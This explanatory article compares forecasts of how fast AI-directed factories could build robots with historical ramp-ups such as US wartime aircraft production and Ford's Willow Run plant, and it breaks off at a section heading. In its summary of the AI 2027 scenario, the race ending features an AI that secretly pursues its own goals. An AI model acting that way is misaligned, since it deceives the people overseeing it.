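# How fast could robots and factories be built? AI industrial-explosion scenarios compared with historical production ramp-ups

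## The claim and how production growth is measured

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once AI-directed machines can build more such machines. Robots work in factories that make more robots and factory equipment, which then go into new factories. The term is modeled on the older "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could speed up the design of better AI systems. Writers on the subject disagree mostly about how fast an industrial explosion would be. At the fast end, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has robot output reaching something like a million a month within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive work.

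*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough research note, gives several reasons why the speed of an industrial explosion matters. If it were fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage before rivals caught up. Extra energy and computer chips would also go towards further AI development.

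Factories do not compound in this way today, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes this to labour. A company can order more machine tools but not the machinists to run them, and machines without operators are a waste of money. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining investment replaces worn-out equipment. AI that could do skilled work would make labour a manufactured good, and owners could then put most of their output back into new capacity. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This payback time measures the incentive to buy robots, not how soon they could be delivered.

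The claim depends heavily on the premise that AI able to do any remote job could also run a robot. Binder argues that the missing piece has been control, not hardware, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, from handling radioactive material to surgery. He concedes that current AI systems are not close to having this ability. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) observe that most of today's humanoids (robots of roughly human shape and size) cannot do much useful work. The production question is how quickly the machines could be built if the necessary capabilities arrive.

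### Three stages

Forethought splits the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance through phones that watch the job and give advice, and improves how firms plan and organise. Forethought guesses that better-performing workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving out of office work would double it again. It multiplies these gains and rounds the result to about tenfold. *The industrial explosion*, the forum version of the same note, allows a few years for this stage. The gain is one-off because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

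In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought pictures an array of machines spread over many factories, which make parts for one another and together can reproduce the whole array, rather than a single robot that copies itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures at atomic scale and might double in number within days or weeks. (*When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought podcast, calls the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".) The comparisons that follow cover only the first two stages, because records of aircraft plants and solar factories have some bearing on those but none on the third.

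Forethought expects an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, whereas someone has to build each robot, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capacity and getting its first output, and it is part of every cycle of the loop.

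### Output, stock and doubling time

Robot figures can refer to the production rate, which is the number of units made in a year or a month, or to the stock, which is the number in use, and the two are easy to confuse. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, gives both for factory robots in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the stock grew 9% to 5 million. A 9% rise is roughly 410,000 machines, so something like 190,000 old ones must have left service. Even if annual installations never grew again, the stock would still rise for years. In a fast ramp-up (the period in which output climbs from a low level to mass production), recent production is a much larger share of the total. When output doubles every year, the latest year's production makes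 up about half of all the units ever built.

Growth in either quantity can appear as an annual multiplier, which is one year's figure divided by the previous year's, or as a doubling time. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (annual multiplier)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take American fighter aircraft in the Second World War, whose output Denain and Rivière put at 2.8 times the previous year's during the build-up. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 2.8 is 1.030, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.030, or about 8 months.

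| Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 87 months |
| 1.5 | about 21 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 2.8 | about 8 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | about 3.6 months |

The formula assumes smooth growth, but factory output rarely grows smoothly. A plant may make nothing for nine months and then a great deal, and a growth multiplier calculated from a base near zero can be almost any size.

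The literature also reports acceleration, the ratio between two annual growth multipliers. Fighter output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge in demand and 2.8-fold a year after it, an acceleration of about 2.2. The doubling time shrank by a larger factor, from about 37 months to 8.

The sources also differ in what they mean by "doubling". Denain and Rivière mean the doubling of yearly production. Forethought's doubling times are for the stock of robots and other physical machinery, and start at about a year to a few years. Binder's are for the physical output of an entire automated economy. He measures this in goods rather than GDP because the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse as machines made everything. These measures could all grow at similar rates over a long period of steady growth, but early in a ramp-up, robot production could double several times while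 the economy hardly grew.

### What counts as a robot

The world produced about 7,000 or about 50 million robots in 2025, depending on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate production of 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) uses an even broader definition that includes self-driving cars.

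ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. This definition excludes manipulators under remote control, although Binder's argument draws heavily on them. ISO defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes, for automation in an industrial setting. Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts those for professional use separately and reports almost 250,000 shipments in 2025.

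Even "humanoid" can be defined in different ways. In its first count of humanoids, the federation reported about 7,000 sales in 2025, less than half of Denain and Rivière's production figure for the same year. Its definition, according to Reuters in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people, but not legs. It excludes consumer and military models. Some of the gap probably comes from those exclusions and some from the difference between robots made and robots sold, but the two sources do not give enough detail to determine how much each contributes.

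Scenario texts often use the word "robot" without specifying a type. If it means a machine that can replace a manual worker, robot vacuum cleaners don't count and today's humanoids are at best precursors. An industrial explosion would not need humanoids specifically. Binder's automated workforce is mostly robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases, so a count of humanoids could miss much of it.

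### Growth from a tiny base

Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output is doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year. If that trend continued to 2031, production would reach about 75 million humanoids a year. They treat this figure as speculative, partly because growing from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. A small maker can add staff and buy parts that suppliers already sell, while the larger step requires another half a million sets of motors and gearboxes every year and the factories to assemble them. Also, most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, which is weak evidence of future sales to people who need work done. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of robotic arms, a long-established product, doubles about every eight years.

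Growth from a small base is still some evidence that production can keep growing quickly. Humanoid robot production is growing faster than production of many products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so they can still make improvements that a mature industry has already made. In one of their scenarios, Denain and Rivière take a middle position and assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027.

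Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives order-of-magnitude estimates for growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. That growth takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if production doubles every year. Tesla's car production grew faster than that in many years. At the 2.8-fold yearly growth of wartime fighter production, it would take about 11 years, and at the current growth rate for humanoid robots, a little over 8. But each doubling requires a larger increase in output, from 10,000 more robots a year in the first to about 500 million more in the last.

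### Learning curves

The cost and labour needed to make each unit of a product tend to fall as manufacturers make more of it. A learning curve describes this fall, usually as a fixed percentage for each doubling of cumulative output. Todd uses 20%, the figure for solar energy, from a range of 5 to 40% across industries. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, would reduce the cost to about 11% of its starting level, so a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost around $10,000. The same robot would still cost $60,000 at 5% per doubling, but about $600 at 40%.

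Forethought expresses this idea as the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. Its survey of published estimates gives 3 for the economy as a whole, close to what Todd's 20% implies, and between 2 and 10 for energy industries. Its only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

Forethought argues that the learning curve also speeds up growth in the feedback loop, because if robots become twice as easy to make, the same robots can make new ones twice as fast. If the first three doublings of the stock take a year each, the next three half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on, the total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. No real industry could keep doubling this way indefinitely, and Forethought sets resource limits aside when it makes the argument. It is also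 doubtful that cheaper production means faster production where something other than cost limits output, such as the months it takes to commission a plant.

Some of the productivity growth attributed to learning from experience may instead be a response to pressure to meet demand. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki) uses archival records of American aircraft production in the Second World War to study how plants responded to government orders. Larger orders raised productivity, and the gains were concentrated in the plants with the tightest capacity. A robot industry facing enormous demand could benefit from the same effect, but wartime learning is a poor guide to an industry with spare capacity.

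### The binding constraint

Each robot needs a full set of parts, a factory and someone or something to assemble it. At any moment, the input that is scarcest relative to need limits output and is called the binding constraint. Adding more of the other inputs does not raise output until this constraint eases, and then another input becomes the limit.

Demand is arguably the current constraint on humanoids, since there is little useful work for them to do. If that changed overnight, Denain and Rivière expect the first limit to be factories. The next would be reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Even if every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, current supply would be enough for roughly 500,000 robots a year. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out at about 1.25 million. Cameras would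 hardly be a constraint, because a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world already makes. All of these limits would rise as suppliers expanded.

At higher levels of output, different inputs become scarce. Todd expects production to expand through existing car plants until they are all in use, after which the time needed to build new factories becomes the main limit. Binder considers a whole economy in the first years of automation and expects machine tools to be in short supply and electricity generation to grow relatively slowly. A claim about "the bottleneck" for robots is therefore not very informative unless it includes a level of output and a date.

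### The kinds of evidence

Scenario texts and rough estimates give the disputed speeds and the assumptions behind them. Historical records, from wartime arms production and from China's electric-car, battery and solar industries, show how fast output of complicated goods has grown when governments or buyers wanted it badly. Denain and Rivière point out that such a reference class (a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one) does not show which component or plant would limit robot production. Identifying those limits requires data on what robot makers produce now, how long companies have taken to build or convert factories, and how many of each part the world makes. All of that evidence describes industry managed by humans.

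Economy-wide models estimate how fast production could grow if machines supplied the labour and each industry still had to buy its inputs from the others, which no historical record can show. The remaining question is how far AI could improve on the pace that human engineers and managers have set. No past case exists to measure, so the evidence consists of forecasts and informed guesses, such as Todd's that a scale-up with superintelligent help might go 2 to 10 times faster than history would suggest.

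## The robot numbers in AI scenarios and rough estimates

The figure of a million robots a month comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and describe much of it as guesswork. The story splits into two endings late in 2027. In one, OpenBrain races on with an AI that secretly pursues its own goals; in the other, it slows down and replaces that AI with one that humans can check. Both endings include the figure of a million robots a month, but at different dates and counting different machines.

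### A million robots a month

In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's new weapons, set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the authorities waive red tape. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. Some of the new capacity is used to make consumer goods or weapons, but most is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month.

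Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything for itself. In the story it doubles faster because it can buy from the ordinary economy and cannibalise what is already there. They expect this help to matter most early on, while the zones still depend on outside shipments. The one-year figure describes the zones' whole economy, and robot output has to grow much faster than that during 2028 to reach a million a month.

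The slowdown ending reaches a million robots a month about six months sooner. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, though superintelligence is still two months off. American plants build about a million cars a month, so Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that buying and converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts doing this. In the next step of the story, output is forecast to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

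That is ten times what the converted plants would make, and the difference seems to come at least partly from counting more kinds of machine. The million includes humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. A later note adds that many of the new "robots" are really stationary machine tools, such as very precise metal 3D printers. There is no breakdown, so humanoids could be anything from a small minority to most of the total. The race ending refers only to "robots", without specifying what kinds.

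### How fast output would have to grow

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. That could be an enormous jump or a fairly ordinary one, depending on which of today's machines is used as the baseline. The table uses counts by Denain and Rivière and treats a year's output as the production rate in the middle of that year.

| Starting point | Increase needed for 12 million a year | Time until the end of 2028 | Doubling time of output |
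|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | 750-fold | 42 months | about 4.4 months |
| 200,000 humanoids a year, projected for the end of 2027 | 60-fold | 12 months | about 2 months |
| 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 | 21-fold | 42 months | about 9.5 months |
| 16 million drones in 2025 | none | – | – |

For humanoids, the second row is the fairer test of the scenario, since hardly anything unusual happens to factories before 2028. It requires nearly six doublings in a single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 firms such as Tesla have built large fleets of robots and the factories to go with them. They give no number, but if the base were well above 200,000 a year, fewer doublings would be needed.

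The first row looks less extreme next to the current trend. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would double seven times from mid-2025 to the end of 2028 and reach about 2 million a year, even without superintelligence. The scenario's figure is six times that, and even the 2 million assumes the continuation of a trend that starts from a tiny base.

Under a loose enough definition of "robot", the scenario's figure requires no growth in production. The world already makes about 4 million wheeled robots and drones a month. If autonomous vehicles count, American car plants could reach a million robots a month by adding sensors and a computer to the cars they already build, which would not be an industrial explosion.

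The figure is also a poor guide to how many robots are at work. If output climbed smoothly from 200,000 a year to a million a month over 2028, manufacturers would build about 3 million robots that year, fewer than the 5 million industrial robots that factories already use. That total fits the slowdown ending, in which the new robots could take some people's jobs in May 2028, but there are far too few to take everyone's, and the Pentagon gets first pick.

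### The speed-up over the Second World War

Kokotajlo and colleagues base their scenario on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. They assume a similar conversion would go about five times faster because a million superintelligences would run it. They call this factor a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain about it. The AIs would be on the phone to every supplier at once, know where every part was, and tell each worker what to install and where.

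As a sign that such speed is possible, they cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this with "a massive grain of salt" and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth. The comparison is also weak because filling a data centre mostly means installing equipment that other firms know how to make in quantity, whereas a robot ramp-up would have to create much of its own supply chain.

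The factor of five fits the race ending. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to 12 million is a 60-fold rise, which would take about four years at the pace of wartime fighter production, which grew 2.8-fold a year. At five times that pace, it would take a little under ten months, so it could happen within 2028. The slowdown ending needs the same rise in six months, which is too fast even with the scenario's assumed fivefold speedup, unless vehicles and machine tools make up much of the million.

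One of the scenario's authors, Scott Alexander, uses a smaller factor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he writes that if officials in the 1940s could convert industry to war production in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. His example is Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant, which had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and a parent company that already knew how to build and staff factories. He expects a superintelligence to have the same advantages. Investors would rush in, governments would fear falling behind a rival, and OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car companies except Tesla combined. He is still sceptical of the result, but says he can object only on "vague heuristics" and that the other forecasters have researched the question carefully.

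With a threefold speed-up, the 60-fold rise takes about 16 months, and production reaches a million robots a month in the spring of 2029 instead of late 2028. With no speed-up, it reaches that rate at the end of 2031. The choice between three and five therefore matters much less than whether robot factories could keep up even the wartime pace for four years, and whether AI could shorten the slow parts of the work by any large factor.

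### Weighing a car factory

The one-year doubling time comes from a separate comparison with car factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggest that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might reproduce itself about as quickly.

One rough estimate of how quickly a car factory produces its own weight in cars uses the Empire State Building as a stand-in, lacking a weight for the factory itself. The building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or about 0.13 tons per square foot. At that density, Tesla's 4.5-million-square-foot Shanghai factory would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in under five months. The estimate suggests the true time is even shorter,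 because a skyscraper needs stronger supports than a low building and probably weighs more per square foot.

The arithmetic is correct, but the Shanghai plant makes its 1.5 million tons of output from steel, aluminium, glass and electronics that other firms have already produced. Most of the heavy work happens in those firms' mines, smelters and chip plants, and the 590,000 tons does not include the weight of those facilities.

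The calculation has some room for this, since a year's cars weigh about 2.5 times as much as the factory. The claim would still hold for the whole supply chain if the suppliers' plants, counting only the share of each that serves Shanghai, weighed less than 1.5 times as much as the car factory. If they weighed four times as much, the chain would take about two years to produce its own weight. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates how quickly such a chain adds up. Steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics, and a factory requires machinery, steel and concrete. All of these industries must double before the economy has doubled.

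Weight is also a crude measure of usefulness. A factory that has made its own weight in cars can't use those cars to stamp more car doors. Someone still has to build the presses, the conveyors and the new plant, and the calculation leaves out the time this takes.

None of this weakens the figure for 2028 much. The robot zones can buy steel from existing mills, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have them make mining equipment and solar panels in advance, for when the robot economy becomes as large as the human one. The missing suppliers matter for growth after 2028. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up roughly 30-fold (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) within a few years, which would cut the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about eight months.

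If robot output also doubled every eight months from the end of 2028, the world would have built about 50 million of these robots by mid-2030, just over half the number of cars it makes in a year. But in the race ending, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and then spreads over the prairies and icecaps. These passages imply much faster growth than the doubling times given with them. The most likely source of that faster growth is another comparison in the appendix, with insects that multiply in weeks and algae that double twice a day. That comparison applies to a kind of technology that car factories can't make.

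### Todd's conversion of the car industry

For the details of how many robots this implies and when, Alexander refers readers to Todd's rough estimate of January 2025. It treats the car industry as a machine for turning out a certain weight of product:

90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 1.7 billion robots a year

1.7 billion × 50% conversion efficiency ≈ 840 million robots a year

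Todd rounds this to a billion a year, and thinks car plants could reach it in perhaps under five years. Getting there in five years from his starting point of 10,000 humanoids a year would require tenfold growth every year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Fighter production in the war never sustained growth near that rate for so long. The 50% is Todd's allowance for things going less than perfectly, and he gives no derivation for it.

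Todd's method gives about nine robots for each car (1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80), while the scenario's slowdown ending gives one. Applying his ratio to a tenth of American car production gives about 940,000 robots a month, which is suspiciously close to the scenario's million, though this may be a coincidence. The two ratios cannot both be right for the same kind of robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid plant makes about as many units per square foot as a car plant, which supports the lower ratio.

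Several commenters also argued that the estimate was too high, because a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car and so needs more machine time per kilogram. He accepted that another factor of two would be reasonable, but replied that this hardly matters in an order-of-magnitude estimate. Half a billion robots a year would still transform the economy. That reply holds for a factor of two, but if the true ratio is one robot per car, the estimate is too high by closer to a factor of ten and falls from a billion robots a year to 90 million.

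A reader of Todd's newsletter went further and rejected the comparison with cars. The reader argued that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck. Car plants are surrounded by suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and a shortage at any of them can stop production. Cars are also simple and forgiving to assemble, whereas a robot's joints need tight tolerances and each finished robot needs calibration. The reader preferred a comparison with surgical robots and the chambers used to make computer chips, which cost millions of dollars, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Parts of this already look too pessimistic, since manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and weren't making each one by hand in a laboratory. The point about suppliers is much harder to dismiss, because a calculation by weight doesn't account for a shortage of parts such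 as gearboxes.

The suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium production seems too high. On Todd's figures, Tesla's Optimus humanoid draws about 0.3 kilowatts, so it needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. A billion batteries of that size would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, and Denain and Rivière put the world's current battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The robots would therefore need about 20% more than all the batteries made today, which would still be a serious problem because electric cars need batteries too.

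Todd argues that a billion robots a year would find buyers because robot labour would be cheap. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles this, and electricity adds three cents. Running the AI could cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to fall about threefold each year, which would eventually bring the total below $1 an hour. If each robot lasts three years, making a billion a year would keep about 3 billion in use. The estimate assumes that the robots can replace people. Clumsier ones would sell in smaller numbers, mainly for jobs such as warehouse work. Safety rules or a public backlash could also hold back sales for years, even after the robots were good enough.

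Todd's figure of 17 years of annual doubling is for his slower case, in which car factories cannot or do not switch to making robots and companies have to build their own plants. Many large companies have sustained growth of about 30% a year, which he treats as a lower bound. At that rate, reaching a billion robots would take 44 years. He guesses that superintelligent help would shorten the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5. That range includes both speeds like the scenario's and speeds not far from those of an ordinary industrial boom.

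### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose earlier work led to one of the main economic models of AI takeoff, made the calculation by weight before either text, in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Todd said his estimate held nothing very new for anyone who had followed Shulman, and *AI 2027* links to the interview in its passage on AI directing human workers. The three sources agree partly because they share an argument, so their agreement adds little evidence.

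Shulman began with the small size of the robot industry, which made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, the better ones at about $50,000, and took in tens of billions of dollars. Car makers produced over 60 million cars and took in more than $2 trillion. If the car industry made the same mass of robots instead, he said, that would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. At 1,500 kg a car, that allows 90 kg per robot if no mass is lost in the conversion. Todd starts from more cars and halves the result, so he reaches the same figure.

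Shulman thinks a factory worker spends only a limited part of the day on physical movements, and the rest on looking at things and deciding what to do. Before there are robots, an AI could take over the looking and deciding while untrained people and former office workers did the physical work, as in Forethought's first stage. He thinks manual labour within a rich country could increase tenfold this way, enough to build the first waves of robots. An industry ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present economy, could then make 10 billion humanoids a year.

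Shulman then estimated the doubling time from costs. A robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months. But that is a financial return at today's prices, and today's firms spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. If the whole system has to reproduce itself in one year, the factory has to recover its cost in that year, so the capital cost charged to each robot rises about tenfold. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the end of payments for skilled human labour to bring savings of tenfold or more, offsetting this increase. He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first, and later within months.

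The estimate depends entirely on the two tenfold factors, neither of which was measured. The rise in capital cost follows fairly directly from the shorter period, but the savings are a forecast about robots that nobody had designed. If the savings were only threefold, each robot would cost about three times as much as in his sums, and the doubling time would lengthen accordingly. As with Binder's payback time, a high return does not show how soon anyone could build the gearbox factories.

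The scenario's rate of a million robots a month is cautious by the standards of people who accept the basic argument. Shulman, who influenced the scenario, described a faster timeline in which robots outproduce all human arms and legs, of which there are billions, in less than a year. The race ending has about 3 million robots after a comparable time. Commenters on Todd's estimate differed just as widely, and one guessed that output would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, some 80 times the scenario's rate.

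### Other scenarios and later revisions

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) describes a much slower path. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and uses the forum name romeo, wrote the story over three Sundays and warns that it is not very well researched. In it, China has 200 million robots in the first half of 2032 and makes 100 million a year, while the United States has 40 million. Most of the robots can do only low-skilled handling work, and about a tenth are in people's homes.

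In romeo's story, China's output is eight times the million robots a month of *AI 2027*, but it arrives more than three years later and grows more slowly. It starts from about 300,000 robots installed in China in 2024, so the rise is about 330-fold in eight years, or a doubling roughly every 11 or 12 months. This growth comes from ordinary competition and cheap manufacturing, before AI can fully automate even computer programming in January 2033. The value of China's robots grows only tenfold, from $40 billion to $400 billion, and the other factor of ten in their number comes from a fall in price from $20,000 to $2,000 each. American robots still cost $10,000, so the same $400 billion buys a fifth as many.

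*Android Dreams* uses the same mechanism. A fictional robotics firm called Waytek and its imitators consume Chinese hardware "by the billions", which could mean dollars or parts and can't be converted into a number of robots. Costs in China fall 20% with each doubling of manufacturing volume, the same rate Todd uses, and growing demand for cheap hardware widens China's lead over the United States.

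Others doubt that the physical side could move nearly this fast. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a participant named Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of AI managing without people within 20 years at under 10%, and his median is 50 years. In his experience, physical projects always take longer than people expect, even when the robot is a simple wheeled box that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. His estimates are for a harder goal than mass production, since robots could be numerous long before they could manage without people. By contrast, a reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion thought its scenario was close to the one in *AI 2027*, but perhaps two to four times slower.

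The AI Futures Project has since moved back the dates in *AI 2027*. In August 2026 it judged that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held to the end and applied to factories as well as software, the million robots a month would arrive between mid-2029 and the second half of 2030. The group's new scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't step in, but the United States and China agree to hold it back until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan still involves economic growth "roughly doubling every year", presumably meaning that the economy doubles, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

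## Wartime records of aircraft, tanks, rubber, drones and shells

American factories delivered 2,141 military planes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. Kokotajlo and colleagues had this mobilisation in mind when they assumed that superintelligences could convert factories about five times faster. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, gives output in number of planes and in airframe weight. Weight better reflects the work involved, because the average plane roughly tripled in weight between the start of 1941 and the end of 1944.

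| Year | Military planes | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight with spare parts (million lb) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |
| 1945, to August | 46,001 | – | 580.3 | – |

Aircraft output grew fastest in 1941, although the United States did not enter the war until December of that year. The number of planes built more than tripled, doubling about every seven months, and their total weight grew even faster. Growth then slowed every year. The 1944 slowdown was partly deliberate, because the military reduced its requirements after monthly output peaked at 9,113 planes in March. But growth had already fallen to 1.8-fold in 1943, when plants were still behind on their orders.

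Foreign buyers supported the American aircraft industry before the American government did. In 1937 a third of its production went abroad, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry. The home market was tiny, and in 1938 American firms built only 42 civilian planes with room for five or more passengers. Ilzetzki attributes the boom in fighter production in 1940 and 1941 to aid for allies in Europe. Annual output in 1941 was nine times that of 1939, and it grew only another fivefold by 1944.

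Production of heavy bombers, the Army Air Forces' first priority, grew faster than the industry's output as a whole. Plants delivered 61 in 1940, 313 in 1941, 2,576 in 1942, 9,485 in 1943 and 16,045 in 1944. Growth averaged fourfold a year but ranged from eightfold in 1942 to 1.7-fold in 1944. Humanoid output is growing at the same average pace today and reached about 16,000 in 2025. The bomber record shows that output of a complicated product can grow an average of fourfold a year for four years, at least from a tiny base and with priority for an industry's resources.

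Between 1940 and 1944, the aircraft industry's floor space grew perhaps twelvefold, its workforce sixteenfold and its output by weight 45-fold. *The Production Record* credits new production techniques more than any other factor. Labour seems to have mattered at least as much, since output per worker rose only about 2.8-fold. The two are hard to separate, because assembly lines let plants hire people they could never have trained as pre-war aircraft mechanics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), the industry employed at most 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. A robot ramp-up would need a similar source of labour, at first mostly people directed by AI, as in Forethought's first stage.

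### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which Alexander uses as his example of a fast conversion, took almost three years to reach full speed. Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after receiving its first contract for parts of the B-24, a four-engine bomber that another company had designed. The bomber had more than 1.2 million parts. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night to design the tooling, which included over 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require.

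The Willow Run building went up quickly. Sherman's timeline for a local newspaper dates the start of production to November 1941, seven months after groundbreaking. Finished bombers took much longer. The first left the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, according to the Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, while Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the first flight to September 1942, after 17 months. By then the Detroit press was attacking Ford for its slowness, and critics had nicknamed the plant "Willit Run?"

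Ford's bomber output stayed low through much of 1943. *The Production Record* credits Ford with 6,791 complete planes over the war, and *World War II*, an online history, counts 5,476 in 1944 and 1945. If the two counts are comparable, Ford completed only about 1,300 planes in the 32 months to the end of 1943. By March 1944 it was building a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, a museum record. Figures for peak monthly output range from 540 in *Willow Run*, a company history, to 650 in The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941*.

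The museum's total of 8,685 bombers is higher than the official count of Ford's planes, probably because some left Willow Run as kits. Ford trucked these to aircraft firms in Tulsa and Fort Worth for final assembly, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*.

Several problems caused the delay. The Army issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and further changes slowed or stopped production after the plant opened. The plant was badly suited to a changing design because it relied on thousands of purpose-made dies, and a new shape could make a die useless. Ford's car-making habits also caused trouble. Car workers could enlarge a hole to make a fender fit, but General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) describes how engineers from Convair, the B-24's designer, had to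 explain that this was unacceptable for aluminium aircraft parts. Ford and the authorities had also assumed that workers would commute, but the plant needed more than 40,000 of them, and a new settlement was built nearby to house them.

AI could probably shorten some of this work greatly. Ford's engineers spent four months producing five miles of blueprints a day, and much of that was calculation and drawing. Cutting 30,000 dies and housing a workforce the size of a town would be harder to speed up. Ford took 35 months to go from groundbreaking to producing a bomber an hour. At five times that pace, it would take seven months, about the time the scenario's faster ending allows. At Alexander's threefold speed-up, it would take about a year.

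Willow Run eventually justified the investment. In 1944 it produced more airframe weight than any other American plant, and more than half as much as all of Germany. But if the war had ended in 1943, Ford's elaborate tooling would have contributed very little. Large new plants would likewise contribute little in a scenario that needs most of its growth within a single year.

### What car makers converted

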